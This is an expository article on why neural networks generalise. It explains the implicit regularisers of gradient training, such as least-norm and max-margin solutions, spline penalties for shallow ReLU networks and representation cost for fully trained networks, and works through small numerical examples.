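# Explaining why neural networks generalise by finding the optimisation problem that gradient training implicitly solves

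## What does it mean to say that training solves a hidden optimisation problem?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the list of pixel values in an image, into an output by multiplying, adding and applying simple nonlinear functions, one layer after another. To train a network, a programmer collects examples with known answers, then runs a procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs match those answers. The training loss measures the mismatch on these examples, usually as a sum of squared differences when the answers are numbers. The test error measures the mismatch on examples not used in training. The goal of training is a network that generalises, which means it predicts accurately on new data drawn from the same source as the training data.

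The standard training procedure is gradient descent, which starts from some initial weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the training loss falls most steeply. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the training loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, which is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The weights then follow a smooth path, which makes the mathematics easier, although a computer can only run the version with finite steps.

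Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough adjustable weights to fit the training data in many different ways. A setting of the weights that fits every training point exactly is an interpolating solution, and an overparameterised network usually has infinitely many. All of them have the lowest possible training loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training reaches. Their predictions can differ widely away from the training points.

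The classical "no free lunch" theorem limits what any rule can learn from data alone. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) states it for yes-or-no questions. For any learning rule and any number m of training examples, there is a source of data for which a perfect predictor exists but the rule's expected error is at least 1/2 − m/(2N), where N is the number of possible inputs. The small improvement over random guessing comes from memorising the examples. So a rule that does better must favour some functions over others, and the favoured functions must suit the data.

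Older theory put this preference into the choice of model. A model with few parameters can't fit just anything, so if it fits the data, that is some evidence that it has found a real pattern. This argument fails for large networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard networks easily fit training images whose labels have been replaced with random ones, and even images made of random pixels. The same networks had low test error when trained on the true labels, but high test error when trained on random labels, because there was no pattern to learn. Explicit regularisers, meaning penalties that a programmer adds to the loss to discourage complicated solutions, helped somewhat but were neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

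If the model allows bad solutions and nobody has penalised them, the obvious suspect is the training procedure. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. The most ambitious way to describe it is to find a regulariser R, a function that scores solutions, such that the weights at the end of training solve

minimise R(w) subject to L(w) = 0.

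This is the hidden optimisation problem, or equivalent problem. R isn't written into the program; mathematicians identify it afterwards by proving that training ends at the solution of the explicit problem. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, call such a characterisation the hope of the theory, but don't expect one always to exist. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that "implicit regularisation", the usual name for the phenomenon, means only that the algorithm behaves as if it preferred certain solutions, which doesn't guarantee good generalisation.

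### Linear regression

In one case the whole programme can be carried through in a few lines. A linear model predicts w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d for an input x with d coordinates. Suppose there are n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), with n smaller than d, and that at least one w fits them all. The training loss is

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and its gradient is

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

The gradient is a sum of the training inputs xᵢ, each multiplied by the current error on that example. Every step of gradient descent therefore adds a combination of the xᵢ to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they are always a combination of the xᵢ, which means they stay in the span of the inputs.

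Now suppose training reaches an interpolating solution ŵ, and let w′ be any other. Both give the right answer on every training example, so their difference v = w′ − ŵ satisfies v·xᵢ = 0 for every i. That makes v perpendicular to each input, and hence to ŵ, which is a combination of inputs. By Pythagoras,

‖w′‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of w. Every other interpolating solution is longer than ŵ. Gradient descent from zero has found the unique interpolating solution of least norm, although the norm appears nowhere in the loss.

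That argument shows which solution training reaches if it reaches one. Zhao insists on treating whether it reaches one as a separate question. For linear regression, convergence is easy to prove. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix A and write r for the vector of errors on the training examples. Under gradient flow, r changes at the rate −AAᵀr, so the errors shrink exponentially to zero whenever an exact fit exists. There is no comparably simple proof for models with several layers of weights.

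In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out that the argument also holds for any sequence of step sizes that brings the loss to zero, for momentum, and for updates that each use a small random batch of examples. Only the choice of initial weights w₀ affects the result. The same reasoning gives the interpolating solution closest to w₀, so R(w) is ‖w − w₀‖, and least norm is the special case w₀ = 0.

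Ridge regression approaches the same solution through an explicit penalty. It adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, and Zhao proves that its solution tends to the least-norm interpolating one as λ shrinks to zero. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the distance between the two solutions as of order λ. The penalty makes the result independent of where gradient descent starts, but the solution no longer fits the data exactly.

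### One data point

For a single training example, x = (1, 2) with answer y = 5, the interpolating solutions are all the weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. They form a line in the plane, which includes the weights (1, 2), (5, 0), (3, 1) and (−1, 3).

Gradient descent from zero can only move along the direction (1, 2), so the weights are always c·(1, 2) for some number c. The prediction on the training example is then 5c, the error is 5c − 5, and a step of size η changes c to c + 5η(1 − c). With η = 0.1, each step halves the distance to 1, so c goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. The weights converge to (1, 2), whose squared norm is 5, compared with 25 for (5, 0) and 10 for both (3, 1) and (−1, 3).

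Ridge regression gives the weights 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2), which is about (0.98, 1.96) for λ = 0.1. The weights that training reaches also depend on where it starts. Training from (4, 0) ends at (4.2, 0.4), and training from (5, 0) leaves the weights unchanged because the error is already zero.

We know the equivalent problem and its solution exactly, but this isn't enough to explain whether the model generalises, because that also depends on the rule that produces the true answers. If that rule has weights (1, 2), the trained model is right on every input, having learned a two-parameter rule from one example. Suppose instead that the weights are (5, 0), so that the second coordinate is irrelevant. The training example is still x = (1, 2) with y = 5, and every step of training is the same. But at the new input x = (1, 0), the model predicts 1, and the right answer is 5.

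The theorem holds in both worlds. In the second world, the true weights minus the trained ones are (4, −2), so the error at a new input x is 4x₁ − 2x₂. This is zero when x is a multiple of (1, 2), so if every future input lies on that line, the model will make no errors even though its weights are wrong. Test error depends on the true rule and on where the new inputs fall, and neither appears in the equivalent problem.

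The second world also contains an interpolating solution, (5, 0), that generalises perfectly despite its large norm. So even a linear model can predict well without a small norm. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes the more general point that, for a given data source and training set, neither low complexity nor small capacity is necessary for generalisation, though either can be sufficient.

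Least norm is still a reasonable choice, since it is hard to name a better one with one example and no other information. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, uses the same theorem to show that least-norm solutions perform well on new data under reasonable assumptions. These assumptions are about the data and have to be checked.

### When the answers are classes

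The mathematics changes when a network classifies its inputs. Let each label y be +1 or −1, and let a linear classifier predict the sign of w·x. The data are linearly separable if some w predicts every training label correctly. The usual loss is the logistic loss, which is log(1 + e^(−u)) on each example, where u = y(w·x). It falls as u grows but never reaches zero. Once a classifier predicts every label correctly, doubling its weights lowers the loss further, so no finite weights minimise the loss, and under gradient descent the weights grow without limit.

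Their length has no effect on the classification, which depends only on their direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction converges, and they identified the limit. For every linearly separable dataset, any starting point and any small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows far more slowly,

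where ŵ solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the maximum-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, and ŵ points in the direction that makes this distance as large as possible while keeping every training point on the correct side.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail, so each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−u). As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary, which have the smallest u, come to contribute more than all the others combined. Late in training, nearly every update is a combination of these examples, called the support vectors. The total length of the updates goes to infinity, so the initial weights become negligible in comparison. A direction built only from the support vectors, with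 non-negative coefficients, satisfies exactly the conditions that identify the maximum-margin solution.

Unlike in regression, the result doesn't depend on the starting point, but this is true only in the limit, which training approaches very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the training loss falls like 1/t, while the direction of the weights approaches its limit only like 1/log t for almost all datasets. In the one-point example, suppose x = (1, 2) has the label +1, the loss is the simpler e^(−u), and gradient flow starts at (5, 0). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 2), so the second weight should be twice the first in the limit. After a time equal to a million steps of size one, the weights are only at about (7.1, 4.2). The limiting classifier puts the new input (1, −1) in the negative class, but the classifier in training labels it positive until a time of about two trillion.

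In Soudry and colleagues' experiment, the slow drift shows up in a real network, a convolutional one trained on the CIFAR-10 collection of small images. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on those same images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory explains how both can happen. As the weights grow, the network's remaining mistakes become more confident, which raises the loss even as the boundary improves. The experiment is weaker evidence that margin explains generalisation, because by epoch 400 the training error was already down to 0.07% and the held-out error to 9.1%, so the last 3,600 epochs improved the held-out error by only about 0.2 percentage points. The theorem also did not strictly apply, because the network wasn't linear.

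### What a full explanation needs

"The network generalises because training implicitly finds the simplest solution" sounds like one claim. It contains at least four.

1. Training reaches the solution of the stated problem.
2. That solution has a description as a function from inputs to outputs.
3. Functions of that kind predict well on the data in question.
4. The idealised model in the theorem matches the network in use.

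For linear regression, the first follows from Pythagoras's theorem. For networks, it takes most of the mathematical work, and success is not guaranteed. Chou and colleagues think the implicit bias of a nonlinear network with many layers may be much more complicated than a single R can express, and they cite recent research suggesting that several kinds of implicit bias act together.

The need to describe the function is easy to miss in a linear model, because describing the weights already does so. Each w gives a different function, and ‖w‖ is the slope of that function in its steepest direction, so least norm means the gentlest slope that fits the data. In a network, many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights coming into it and halving those going out changes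 no prediction, but generally changes the sum of squared weights. "Training finds small weights" is therefore a statement in parameter space, about the weights. We learn little about predictions from it until we translate it into function space, where the network is its input-output function. Soudry and colleagues thought it unclear how to do this in general. Some translations exist, and for certain shallow networks the result is a smooth curve called a spline.

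Whether such functions predict well depends on the world as much as on the algorithm. If an equivalent problem holds for a given network whatever its training labels, it also holds for the random labels used in the random-label experiments, where its solution predicts no better than chance. The regulariser alone therefore can't explain why the network generalises from real labels but not from random ones. Margin-based bounds on test error try to distinguish the two cases by how large a norm or how small a margin each set of labels forces on the solution, but these quantities also depend on the data. The philosophical essay *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) looks for the explanation in statistical features of the data, such as scale invariance and higher-order correlations, which networks exploit when they generalise.

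The match between model and network is the least mathematical of the four and perhaps the easiest to accept without checking. Theorems in this area assume infinitely small steps, infinitely wide layers, unlimited training time or carefully chosen starting weights, and sometimes several of these at once. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) requires a satisfactory theory to apply to real networks, not to infinite limits or modified versions of them. It also objects to explanations tied too closely to one kind of task, such as accounts based on margins, which have no natural meaning for regression or for models that generate text and images. A theorem can idealise, as physics often does by ignoring friction, but somebody has to show that what it leaves out has little effect. In the one-point classifier above, the only idealisation was unlimited training time, yet the classifier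 put a new input in the wrong class for two trillion steps.

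## What is the equivalent problem for a shallow network with a random first layer?

Mathematicians have carried out the translation from weights to functions most completely for a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and never change. Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019), in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, analysed this network for inputs that are single numbers. Its output is

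f(x) = Σₖ wₖ max(0, vₖx + bₖ),

where the sum runs over m neurons. A random draw sets every vₖ and bₖ before training starts, and gradient descent then adjusts only the output weights wₖ.

Neuron k contributes zero on one side of the point ξₖ = −bₖ/vₖ, which Heiss and colleagues call the kink position, and a sloping straight line on the other. As x passes ξₖ from left to right, the slope of f changes by wₖ|vₖ|. The graph of f is therefore made of straight segments joined at the kink positions. The random draw fixes these positions, and training changes only how sharply the graph turns at each one.

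When a shallow network with a random first layer has more neurons than training points, most interpolating solutions zigzag wildly between the points, but gradient training from zero picks a very smooth curve. The proof first shows that gradient flow converges to the same weights as ridge regression with a vanishing penalty. It then shows that, in a wide network, a ridge penalty on the weights acts as a penalty on the bending of the curve.

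### From gradient flow to ridge regression

Since the first layer never changes, the output is linear in w. Let A be the matrix with entries Aᵢₖ = max(0, vₖxᵢ + bₖ), the output of neuron k on training input xᵢ. The predictions on the training set are Aw, so fitting w is linear regression with the hidden layer's outputs as inputs. The Pythagoras argument for linear regression therefore applies, and gradient flow from w = 0 converges to the least-norm solution ŵ.

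Because the problem is linear, we can also write down the weights at every moment on the way. Heiss and colleagues use the loss Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², without the factor ½, and find that after training time T

w(T) = (I − exp(−2T AᵀA)) ŵ.

The eigenvectors of AᵀA give perpendicular directions in weight space, and this formula can be read along each one separately. Along a direction with eigenvalue s, gradient flow has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−2Ts) of the distance from zero to ŵ by time T. The solution of ridge regression, which minimises the same loss plus λ‖w‖², lies at a fraction s/(s + λ) of that distance. Both fractions are near one for large s and near zero for small s.

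The theorem shows that if λ = 1/T, the difference between the two networks goes to zero as T goes to infinity, for any number of neurons and any input dimension. This is weaker than it may look, because both methods converge to ŵ, so any penalty that shrinks to zero, not just 1/T, would give the same limit.

### Stopping early

In practice training often stops well before the loss reaches zero, so it would be useful to know which ridge penalty matches a finite T. Heiss and colleagues derive a rule by looking at the direction that training is changing fastest at time T. The fraction still to go, e^(−2Ts), falls at the rate 2s·e^(−2Ts), which is largest at s = 1/(2T). Gradient flow has then covered 1 − 1/e of the distance in that direction, or about 63%. Requiring ridge regression to cover the same fraction gives

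λ = 1/(2(e − 1)T) ≈ 0.29/T.

The two methods now agree exactly in one direction and only roughly in the others. When s is a tenth of the matched value, gradient flow has covered 9.5% of the distance and ridge regression 14.7%. When s is three times the matched value, the figures are 95% and 84%. Heiss and colleagues present the rule as an approximation and leave the size of the error to later work. They also say that several earlier papers assumed such a match without rigorous proof.

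No single λ makes the two fractions equal for every s, as Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) point out in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. They also show that early-stopped gradient flow exactly minimises the loss plus a quadratic penalty whose strength differs between directions. In the scaling used here, the strength is s/(e^(2Ts) − 1), which is close to 1/(2T) for small s and close to zero for large s. So early stopping solves an explicit optimisation problem, but its regulariser depends on the training inputs as well as on T.

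Ali and colleagues also compared the errors of the two methods. If the true answers are a linear function of the features plus uncorrelated noise of equal variance, the expected squared error of the gradient-flow weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/(2T), at every T and for any inputs. If the true weights also favour no direction on average and each method runs at its best setting, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. Ridge regression is therefore a good guide to the accuracy of early stopping, but the two methods can still disagree at a given input.

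### From small weights to gentle curves

To translate the ridge penalty Σwₖ² into function space, we need to find the smallest penalty that produces a given bend in the curve. Suppose the slope has to rise by 1 near some point, and every |vₖ| is 1. One neuron with w = 1 can do this with a penalty of 1. A hundred neighbouring neurons with w = 0.01 together produce the same change with a penalty of only 0.01. Minimising the penalty therefore spreads a bend over many kinks, which makes the chain of segments look like a smooth curve. It also means that the same bend adds less to the penalty where there are many kinks.

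The exact price follows from the same idea. Take a short interval of width δ around x, and let ρ(x) be the probability density of the kink positions, so that the interval contains about mρ(x)δ kinks. A curve with second derivative f″(x) has to change its slope by f″(x)δ there. The smallest sum of squares that achieves this makes each wₖ proportional to |vₖ|, and its value is

(f″(x)δ)² / Σvₖ² ≈ f″(x)² δ / (m ρ(x) E[v² | x]),

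where the sum covers the neurons in the interval and E[v² | x] is the average of v² among neurons with a kink at x. Adding up all the intervals gives

(1/m) ∫ f″(x)² / (ρ(x) E[v² | x]) dx.

This gives the weight 1/g. Heiss and colleagues define g(x) as ½ρ(x)E[v² | x], including the ½ because they treat neurons with positive and negative v separately. Loosely, g is the density of kinks, but a kink counts for more if its neuron has a large first-layer weight, because a small w then produces a large bend.

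The factor 1/m means that the same curve gets cheaper as the network gets wider. To keep the smoothing constant, the ridge penalty has to grow with the number of neurons, so the theorem sets λ = 2g(0)mμ, where μ is the strength of smoothing in function space. As m grows, the ridge network then converges to the function that minimises

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + 2g(0)μ [∫ f₊″(x)²/g(x) dx + ∫ f₋″(x)²/g(x) dx],

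where f = f₊ + f₋ and the split is the cheapest one available. The part f₊ comes from neurons with positive v. These output zero to the left of their kinks, so f₊ and its slope must vanish far to the left. Likewise, f₋ comes from neurons with negative v and must vanish far to the right. Neither part can bend where there are no kinks.

If g is constant and the two parts bend equally, the penalty simplifies to μ∫f″(x)²dx, and the minimiser is a smoothing spline, a standard statistical tool since the 1960s. As μ goes to zero, the minimiser approaches the natural cubic spline, which passes through every data point. This spline is made of cubic pieces that join smoothly, and it continues as a straight line beyond the data.

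The heuristic above gives the right formula but doesn't prove that the trained network approaches the minimiser. To prove this, Heiss and colleagues construct two more functions: a network whose weights copy the bending of the ideal spline, and a locally averaged version of the ridge network. The ridge network's penalised loss is no higher than the copy's, because it has the lowest loss of any network, and the spline's is no higher than the averaged network's, because the spline has the lowest loss of any function. As m grows, the copy's loss approaches the spline's and the averaged network's loss approaches the ridge network's, so all four losses converge. The last step proves that a function with nearly minimal loss must lie close to the minimiser. With probability approaching one, the network's height and slope therefore become arbitrarily close to the spline's on any bounded interval.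 The second derivatives can't match, because the network's is zero except at the kinks.

Heiss and colleagues tested the whole chain at finite width and training time by training 4,096 neurons on 16 noisy samples of sin(πx), evenly spaced between −1 and 1, until T = 16. The early-stopping rule gives λ ≈ 0.018, which corresponds to μ ≈ 0.014. The gradient-trained network, the ridge network and the ordinary smoothing spline almost coincided between −1 and 1 but differed far outside that range.

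### Three data points

Take the training points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and consider the unweighted problem first, which is to minimise ∫f″(x)²dx among curves through all three. On each interval between data points the solution is a cubic, and its second derivative is continuous and vanishes at both ends of the data. These conditions leave only one curve. Between 0 and 1 it is

f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³,

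and between 1 and 2 it is the mirror image. At x = 0.5 it gives 0.75 − 0.0625 = 0.6875.

This curve has a penalty of 6. The parabola x(2 − x) also passes through the three points, but it has a penalty of 8 on the same interval and gives 0.75 at x = 0.5. Joining the points with straight lines would give 0.5 there, but all the bending would be at a single point, which makes the penalty infinite.

The exact regulariser differs from this idealisation in two ways, and both change the solution. First, the conditions on f₊ and f₋ mean that even a straight line is penalised, because the network has to build it from bent pieces. Second, g is constant only for some random draws of the first layer. The table compares the unweighted spline with two exact calculations for very wide networks trained to convergence.

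| First layer | f(0.5) | f(1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Idealisation: unweighted cubic spline | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| v = ±1, kinks spread evenly from −2 to 2 | 0.702 | 0.652 |
| v and b standard Gaussian, straight lines free | 0.860 | 0.575 |

In the middle row, g is constant wherever there are kinks, so the whole difference comes from the conditions at the two ends. The kinks extend well to the left of the data but not to the right, and the curve is no longer symmetric, even though the data are symmetric.

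The last row shows the effect of the weight alone. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) derives the weight for several common ways of drawing the first layer. For standard Gaussian v and b, it is proportional to (1 + x²)². The penalty on bending is therefore 4 times as large at x = 1 as at x = 0, and 25 times as large at x = 2, so the curve bends mostly on the left. If we subtract 1 from all three inputs, so that the middle point is at zero, both midway predictions become about 0.66. Centring the inputs before training therefore changes the function that the network learns.

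Jin and Montúfar show that g is constant on [−1, 1] when v and b are drawn uniformly from the same symmetric interval. This fits the advice of Heiss and colleagues to scale the data to lie between −1 and 1, because the trained network can otherwise be far from the ordinary spline.

### A dispute over the theorem

Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, had similarly concluded that training only the output weights of a very wide network minimises a weighted integral of the squared second derivative, which gives cubic splines for uniform random weights. Heiss and colleagues learned of this work while writing their own paper, and they argue that its theorem has several flaws.

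Heiss and colleagues' main objection is that Williams and colleagues prove only that the penalised problem for a finite network approaches the one for functions, not that the solutions approach each other. Problems can converge without their solutions converging. For example, the nth function in a sequence could equal x² except for a dip to −1 at 5 + 1/n, narrower than 1/n². At every fixed x, the values converge to x², whose minimum is at zero, yet the minimisers approach 5. Heiss and colleagues rule out such behaviour with their comparison argument. Jin and Montúfar also prove that the solutions converge for squared loss, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons. Cutting the error by a factor of ten therefore takes a hundred times as many neurons.

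Heiss and colleagues also say that the weighting function in the earlier theorem differs from g and gives a slightly wrong description of the learned function. Jin and Montúfar agree that there is an error, but call it minor and attribute it to a typo in the computation.

The remaining objections are about what happens away from the data. Heiss and colleagues say the earlier theorem leaves the function undetermined where there are no kinks, although a real network can only continue in a straight line there. They also say its proof drops the conditions on f₊ and f₋. Their example is a training set in which every answer is 1. The earlier theorem predicts a flat line, whereas the ridge network curves upwards on both sides of the data. A direct linear connection from input to output, trained along with the other weights, can make up for this difference.

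I don't think any of this threatens the main conclusion, which all three papers share.

The disagreement matters mostly outside the range of the data and for random draws that make g uneven. In their later paper on many input dimensions, Heiss and colleagues list both results as characterisations of the same effect and do not repeat the objections.

### Many input dimensions

Four years later, Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2023) extended the theorem to inputs with d coordinates in the second part of *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*. A neuron now outputs max(0, v·x + b), where v is a vector. Its output changes only along the direction s = v/‖v‖, so the kink is a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3, and a hyperplane in general.

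If we group the neurons by direction, all those pointing along s add up to a function φₛ(s·x) of a single number, and the earlier argument about the price of bending applies to it. The network as a whole is the sum of these functions over all directions. Statisticians already used models of this kind. An additive model predicts with a sum of smooth functions, one for each input coordinate, and a generalised additive model can also pass the sum through a fixed function, for example to turn it into a probability. Heiss and colleagues call their version an infinite generalised additive model, because it uses every direction and not only the coordinate axes. For a plain numerical output, it has the form

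f(x) = ∫ φₛ(s·x) ds,

and, up to a constant factor, its regulariser is

P(f) = min ∫∫ φₛ″(r)² / gₛ(r) dr ds,

where the minimum runs over all families of functions φₛ that add up to f and satisfy boundary conditions like those on f₊ and f₋. The weight gₛ(r) is the density of neurons with direction s and a kink at position r along it, multiplied by the average of ‖v‖² among them. When d = 1, there are only two directions, and they give f₊ and f₋.

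Even simple functions can need the extra directions. The product x₁x₂ can't be written as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, but it equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², which is a sum of functions along the two diagonals. The regulariser takes a minimum because the same f can have many decompositions. For instance, x₁² + x₂² is a sum of squares along the axes, but also along the diagonals, and the regulariser uses the mixture of directions with the smallest penalty.

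Jin and Montúfar describe the same kind of network without this inner minimisation. Their regulariser applies a power of the Laplace operator, which measures curvature, to the function, and then takes the Radon transform, which integrates the result over each hyperplane. This gives how much the function bends across each hyperplane, which determines how large the output weights must be for neurons with kinks there. The regulariser then integrates the square of this quantity divided by a weight that again depends on the random draw. Jin and Montúfar admit that the expression is harder to interpret than in one dimension.

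The Radon version has the advantage of an explicit solution in one important case. Suppose the vectors v are uniform on the unit sphere and the b are uniform on a symmetric interval wide enough to cover the data. If the network's output is zero before training, the limiting function is

f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ‖x − xⱼ‖³ + u·x + a,

where the coefficients satisfy Σcⱼ = 0 and Σcⱼxⱼ = 0 and make f fit the data. For the three points above, this gives 1.5 − ¼(|x|³ − 2|x − 1|³ + |x − 2|³), which is again 0.6875 at x = 0.5. The linear part is free here, and the theorem strictly applies to data from which a suitable linear function has been subtracted, although Jin and Montúfar argue that it approximately describes training on the original data. The additive-model theorem needs no such adjustment, and its ridge half covers a much wider range of losses.

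Both descriptions are most informative near the data. Heiss and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 neurons on 64 noisy samples of ‖x‖² from the square [−1, 1]². Inside the square, the network's gradient was close to the true gradient, 2x. Far outside it, the learned surface was a cone, so its steepness stayed constant while the true function kept getting steeper.

### What the theorems assume

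The spline and additive-model theorems are limits for infinitely many neurons. Heiss and colleagues do not bound how many are enough, although Jin and Montúfar's 1/√m rate partly fills this gap. The half of the argument about gradient descent requires squared loss, output weights that start at zero and small steps. The half about ridge regression allows nearly any loss, including non-convex ones, but assumes that all kinks lie in a bounded region. The usual Gaussian and uniform draws violate this assumption, because a first-layer weight v close to zero can put a kink arbitrarily far away. Heiss and colleagues expect that a weaker condition would be enough, and their own experiments used such draws.

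The most restrictive assumption is that the first layer never changes. Jin and Montúfar show that this can hold approximately even when gradient descent trains every weight. With their scaling of the initial weights, the first layer of a very wide network barely moves, and training everything gives nearly the same function as training only the output weights. This is an example of the kernel regime, in which the network's features stay almost fixed. Williams and colleagues object that the first-layer weights of large networks move considerably in practice. The regulariser is different when the features move.

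Within these limits, the theorems supply two of the four parts of a full explanation by identifying the problem that training solves and describing its solution as a function. They don't show that such functions predict well. Heiss and colleagues say that how well these networks generalise can't be determined without assumptions about the source of the data. In the three-point example, the cubic spline's error at x = 0.5 depends on the true function. If that function is sin(πx/2), which passes through all three points, the correct value is 0.707 and the spline is off by only 0.02. If it consists of straight lines between the points, the correct value is 0.5 and the spline is off by 0.19.

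Jin and Montúfar note that the possible splines form a space whose dimension is about the number of training points, however many weights the network has. They suggest that this can explain why overparameterised networks don't overfit. But a spline can also fit random labels, so the explanation also depends on the true function being smooth.

Heiss and colleagues see the dependence on the data as a reason to look for more equivalences. In the long term, they want to find a regulariser for every combination of architecture, training algorithm and settings, so that a programmer can choose the network whose regulariser matches prior beliefs about the problem. This is already partly possible for shallow networks with one input and a fixed first layer. Jin and Montúfar prove that a suitable random draw of the first layer can produce any positive weight on curvature, as long as the integral of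 the weight's reciprocal is finite. They propose estimating from the data where the function should bend most and choosing the draw to match, but they leave testing this to future work.

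## What is the equivalent problem when every layer is trained?

If training also adjusts the first layer, it can move the network's kinks as well as change how sharply the graph turns at each one. The output is then no longer linear in the weights, so the proof that gradient flow behaves like ridge regression fails at its first step. Most papers on fully trained networks instead add weight decay, an explicit penalty on the sum of squared weights, to the training loss and study which function minimises the total. Whether training finds that minimum is a separate, harder question.

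The central quantity is the representation cost R(f) of a function f, which is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a given architecture can compute it. At a minimum of the penalised loss, the network must be using the cheapest weights for its function, since cheaper ones would give the same predictions at a lower total. Minimising over weights is therefore the same as solving

minimise L(f) + λR(f)

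over all functions that the network can compute. The work lies in finding a readable formula for R.

### From squares to absolute values

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, found the formula for networks with one hidden layer, a single number as input and no limit on the number of neurons. Their network computes

f(x) = Σₖ wₖ max(0, vₖx + bₖ) + c,

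and its cost is half the sum of squared weights, ½Σ(wₖ² + vₖ²). The added constants bₖ and c, called biases, carry no penalty.

Multiplying a neuron's vₖ and bₖ by a positive number t and dividing its wₖ by t leaves its contribution to f unchanged, but its term in the objective becomes ½(wₖ²/t² + t²vₖ²). This is smallest when wₖ²/t² and t²vₖ² are equal, where its value is |wₖ||vₖ|. For example, a neuron with w = 8 and v = 2 adds 34 to the objective. Setting t = 2 gives w = 4 and v = 4, which reduces this to 16, the product of the original two weights.

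With every neuron balanced in this way, the cost of the network is Σ|wₖ||vₖ|. But wₖ|vₖ| is the amount by which the slope of f changes at kink k. The cost is therefore the total size of all the slope changes, which for a smooth curve is

∫ |f″(x)| dx.

With a fixed first layer, the penalty was an integral of f″(x)² with a weight that depended on the random draw. When every layer is trained, the penalty is the integral of |f″(x)|, with no weight. The weight disappears because training can move the kinks, so the network doesn't depend on where the random draw put them.

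With the absolute value, spreading a bend over many neurons no longer lowers the penalty. When the first layer was fixed, splitting a slope change of 1 equally among a hundred neurons gave a hundredth of the penalty for a single neuron. When every layer is trained, each of the hundred adds 0.01, so the total is 1, the same as for one neuron.

The exact formula has a second part, since straight lines also cost something. A ReLU neuron is flat on one side of its kink, so a network needs two of them to compute f(x) = x, one for each side of zero, and the cost is 2 although the line has no bend at all. Savarese and colleagues prove that, in general,

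R(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| ),

where f′(−∞) and f′(∞) are the slopes far to the left and far to the right. For the line, these slopes add up to 2. In the examples below, the second part is never larger than the first, so it has no effect.

This equivalence holds at finite width, whereas the spline theorems need the limit of infinite width. For N training points, some network with at most N + 1 neurons has the lowest possible penalised loss.

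### The three points again

Any curve through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere between the first two points and at most −1 somewhere between the last two, so its slope must change by at least 2 in total. The tent function, which rises in a straight line to (1, 1) and then falls in a straight line, changes its slope by exactly 2. It is the only solution, because any steeper stretch or extra bend would add to the total.

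At x = 0.5, the tent gives 0.5 and the cubic spline gives 0.6875. The spline's slope falls from 1.5 to −1.5, so its representation cost is 3, compared with 2 for the tent.

As before, whether the tent or the spline predicts better depends on the true function. The tent is exactly right if that function consists of straight lines between the points, but it is off by 0.21 at x = 0.5 if the function is sin(πx/2), which the spline nearly matches. Training the first layer changes which true functions suit the network, which helps only if the data come from functions with straight pieces.

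### When many functions cost the same

Savarese and colleagues prove that joining neighbouring data points with straight lines always gives a solution, provided the slopes beyond the two ends are chosen well. In general it isn't the only one. For example, the straight lines joining the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) have slopes 0, 1 and 2, so the total slope change is 2. A function that stays at zero until x = 1.5 and then rises with slope 2 passes through all four points with the same total slope change. So does a function that follows the parabola (x − 1)² between x = 1 and x = 2, with straight lines on either side.

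The slope can rise from 0 to 2 between x = 1 and x = 2 in any way that makes its average 1. At x = 1.5, the function with one kink equals 0, the parabola equals 0.25 and the function with two kinks equals 0.5, and any value from 0 to 0.5 is possible. The equivalent problem determines the prediction everywhere except between x = 1 and x = 2.

Savarese and colleagues saw this in training when they fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 neurons, using a very small penalty (λ = 10⁻⁵). Both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but computed visibly different functions.

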